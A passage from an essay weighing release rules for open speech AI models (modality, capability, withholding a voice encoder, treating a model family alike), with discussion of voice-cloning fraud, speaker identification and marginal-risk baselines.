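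Developers should describe such harms next to the estimate, and say who would suffer them, instead of inventing a price. Sharma and colleagues offer a checklist of 82 risks, derived from the incidents, 1,067 reports by Americans and 2,221 online discussions. They found that different groups face different risks. Politicians mostly have to worry about impersonation and voice actors about losing work to copies of their voices, while a celebrity can hire lawyers to have a fake removed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider how a model is used and whom that use affects, as well as the model itself.

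### Is synthesis more dangerous than recognition?

One argument for treating synthesis as more dangerous than recognition is that far more people could misuse voice cloning than mass transcription. Cloning also has identifiable victims, both the person whose voice the fraudster copies and the person who pays. And neither listeners nor software detect clones reliably, so victims often discover the fraud after the money is gone.

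The argument from the number of misusers is sound. The argument about victims mainly shows that the harm from synthesis is easier to see, not that it is greater. Someone arrested because of a phrase in an archived call is just as real a victim, though no one may ever trace the arrest to a recogniser. Weak detection counts against recognition more than against synthesis, because a cloned voice reaches someone who might become suspicious, while recognition gives its victims nothing to notice.

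Even the valid part of the case for deciding release by modality applies to voice cloning, not all speech synthesis. It does not justify withholding preset voices, or publishing speaker identification models or a speech recogniser's voice encoder.

A rule about audio also does not cover text models. One study that Kapoor and colleagues graded describes unskilled fraudsters who use a language model to write personalised emails, and such a model could write a telephone scam script just as well. This is a reason to consider all the tools used in a fraud, but a weak reason to publish a voice-cloning model, because a fraudster with both tools is better equipped than one with only a script.

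Publicly available alternatives weaken the case for withholding all voice synthesis. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice-cloning model with public weights. Its developers urge anyone building a product on it to consider watermarks and consent checks, but let each builder decide. If another developer withholds every kind of synthesis, the maker of a reading app can't use that developer's preset voices, but a fraudster can still download a cloning model from somebody else.

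A developer has little reason to rely on modality when it can test directly whether its models clone voices or identify people. Modality is a rough indicator of risk. Someone who knew only that one model takes in audio and another produces it could sensibly guess that the second is more useful to a fraudster, but a developer knows far more than that about its own models.

### Many small releases

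Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cloned voices cause $1 million of fraud a year and that each new open model raises the total by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people could already do. But after 20 releases, the total is $1 million × $1.05^{20}$, or about $2.65 million a year, so a series of defensible decisions can have a bad result.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is the world without modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, the twentieth release adds 5% measured against the post-AI baseline, but the 20 releases together added 165% since the start. Developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists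 others in use, including human performance and a company's own previous model.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping stricter ones may do little to reduce the total risk. These frameworks mainly concern far greater dangers than voice fraud, but a developer uses the same reasoning when it publishes a voice-cloning model because others already have.

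Williams and colleagues object that a company usually cannot measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards accurately. Some harms also grow with the number of users, even if the new model is no more capable than the old one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against earlier open releases, since nobody can effectively withdraw the weights once they are released.

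The reply that each release adds little is still correct but incomplete. If the twentieth developer holds back, losses fall from $2.65 million to about $2.53 million, and some patients and small companies go without a useful tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, although a moving baseline can lead to gradual "risk creep".

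A developer deciding alone should use the current baseline, because it needs to know what its own release would change. A regulator can influence many developers at once, so it should look at the total change since a fixed date. Developers could help by reporting both figures. Sharma and colleagues suggest that voice services pay into a common fund according to their risk, and that cloning services get some money back only if they pass audits of their watermarks and complaint handling. This would charge services for even small additions to the risk, but a developer that gives its weights away may have no revenue to charge.

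A release can add more risk than it appears to. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that nobody can say which step was dangerous. They also describe an "access ratchet", in which a technology becomes much harder to contain once it is easy to use and profitable for criminals. An installer that works with one command may therefore matter more than a small gain in voice similarity, although similarity scores don't measure ease of installation.

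### Four rules for one model family

A hypothetical model family contains a transcription model, a speaker identification tool and a synthesiser with 20 preset voices, stored as embeddings. A voice encoder turns any new voice sample into an embedding. The identification tool compares this embedding with a database of named people, and the synthesiser uses it to clone the voice. The transcription model has its own encoder, which keeps little information about the speaker's voice. If the developer does not publish a component, it offers access through its own servers, with checks.

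| Rule | Published openly | Main errors | Cost of applying it | Could a regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide by modality | Transcription, identification | Frees identification; restricts preset voices | Almost none | Yes, from a description of the model |
| Decide by capability | Transcription, preset voices | Tests may miss an ability that users can restore | Tests before every release | Yes, with early access and a fixed test |
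| Withhold only the hazardous component | Everything except the voice encoder and the database | Outsiders may replace the encoder | Planning before training; checking old releases | Partly |
| Treat the family alike | All four or none | Frees cloning and identification, or restricts captions | Almost none | Yes |

Few people seem to defend a release rule based on **modality** as a principle. OpenAI's early treatment of Whisper and Voice Engine resembled such a rule, and Mistral once divided its speech licences by modality because of the rights in its preset voices. In the example, publishing the identification tool also publishes the voice encoder. If the developer later opened the synthesiser so that people could use the preset voices, anyone could combine it with the encoder to clone voices.

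Release rules based on modality and on capability treat transcription and cloning the same way. They differ only in that the modality rule opens speaker identification, while the capability rule opens preset voices. The modality rule is therefore better only if open identification tools do more net good than open preset voices, which seems unlikely. An archivist could use an open identification tool to find a politician in old broadcasts, but a hosted one would usually be enough, and far more people need text read aloud.

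A release rule based on capability requires the developer to run tests before release. The developer could try to clone the voices of 100 consenting strangers and to identify the same people from the transcription encoder's output. It should repeat both tests after training the models further, because outsiders will do the same. Recruiting the volunteers might cost a few thousand dollars, and the engineers' time considerably more. Kapoor and colleagues assess each kind of misuse separately, which lends this rule some support, and OpenAI's current restrictions on its hosted voices come close to it.

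A regulator could repeat these tests if the law specified the recordings, the scoring software and a pass mark. Any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could train its model to score just below it. The rule would also allow the release of preset voices that can be used for swatting and fake calls from a bank. That error is tolerable if free substitutes exist, but the developer should record it as a known risk. A synthesiser like Voice Engine is a harder problem, because the developer cannot publish it for its preset voices without also publishing the ability to clone voices.

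**Component.** Withholding the voice encoder solves that problem in the example and also removes the means of identifying new voices. Kyutai and Microsoft both used this approach for a time to prevent abuse. Hutiri and colleagues suggest, for future research, a similar release with only one default voice. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) applies the idea to data, making its code and annotations public but restricting the cloned speech to approved researchers because the original speakers had not specifically agreed to cloning.

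Before training, the engineers must plan how to keep the encoder separate from the rest of the model, and they must check whether earlier releases included the same encoder. A regulator can quickly confirm that the encoder is missing from a release, but not that outsiders can't replace it. To test this, the regulator could give an independent team a fixed budget, say $20,000 and a month, to restore voice cloning. If the team succeeded, the regulator would know that withholding the encoder only delays cloning, and roughly for how long.

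A developer could apply one release decision to its whole family of speech models, either opening them all or keeping them all closed. Alibaba followed the open version of this rule with its Qwen3 speech models, and Neuphonic's argument for local voice AI also favours the open version. Mistral followed the closed version with Voxtral 3. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a piece of research by the "family of models and methods" that will follow from it, since others soon correct the weaknesses of an early version. This is good advice about a synthesiser whose clones are still poor. But their "family" means the research's successors, so their advice does not require a developer to treat transcription like cloning.

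Releasing every speech model openly to make captioning available also releases the speaker identification tool. But if every model stays closed, a journalist has to send a confidential interview to a company's servers to have it transcribed. A single release rule for all four tasks makes sense mainly when one network performs them all and nobody can separate its capabilities. The developer should then base the decision on the most dangerous capability.

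Capability is the best basis for a release decision, and withholding a component is often the best way to restrict a capability. But whether the restriction is still worthwhile depends on the marginal risk, which changes over time and, for voice cloning, varies by language. For speaker identification, the developer should worry most about the database of named voices.

The answer can also change after the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, and recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. For this model family, the developer could re-evaluate whenever a free model clones voices as well as its own, an outsider rebuilds the encoder, or someone adapts the synthesiser to a new language. If a free model has caught up, the developer may have little reason to keep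 cloning restricted. If outsiders have rebuilt the encoder, the developer cannot take back the published synthesiser, but it can warn banks and change the design of the next synthesiser.
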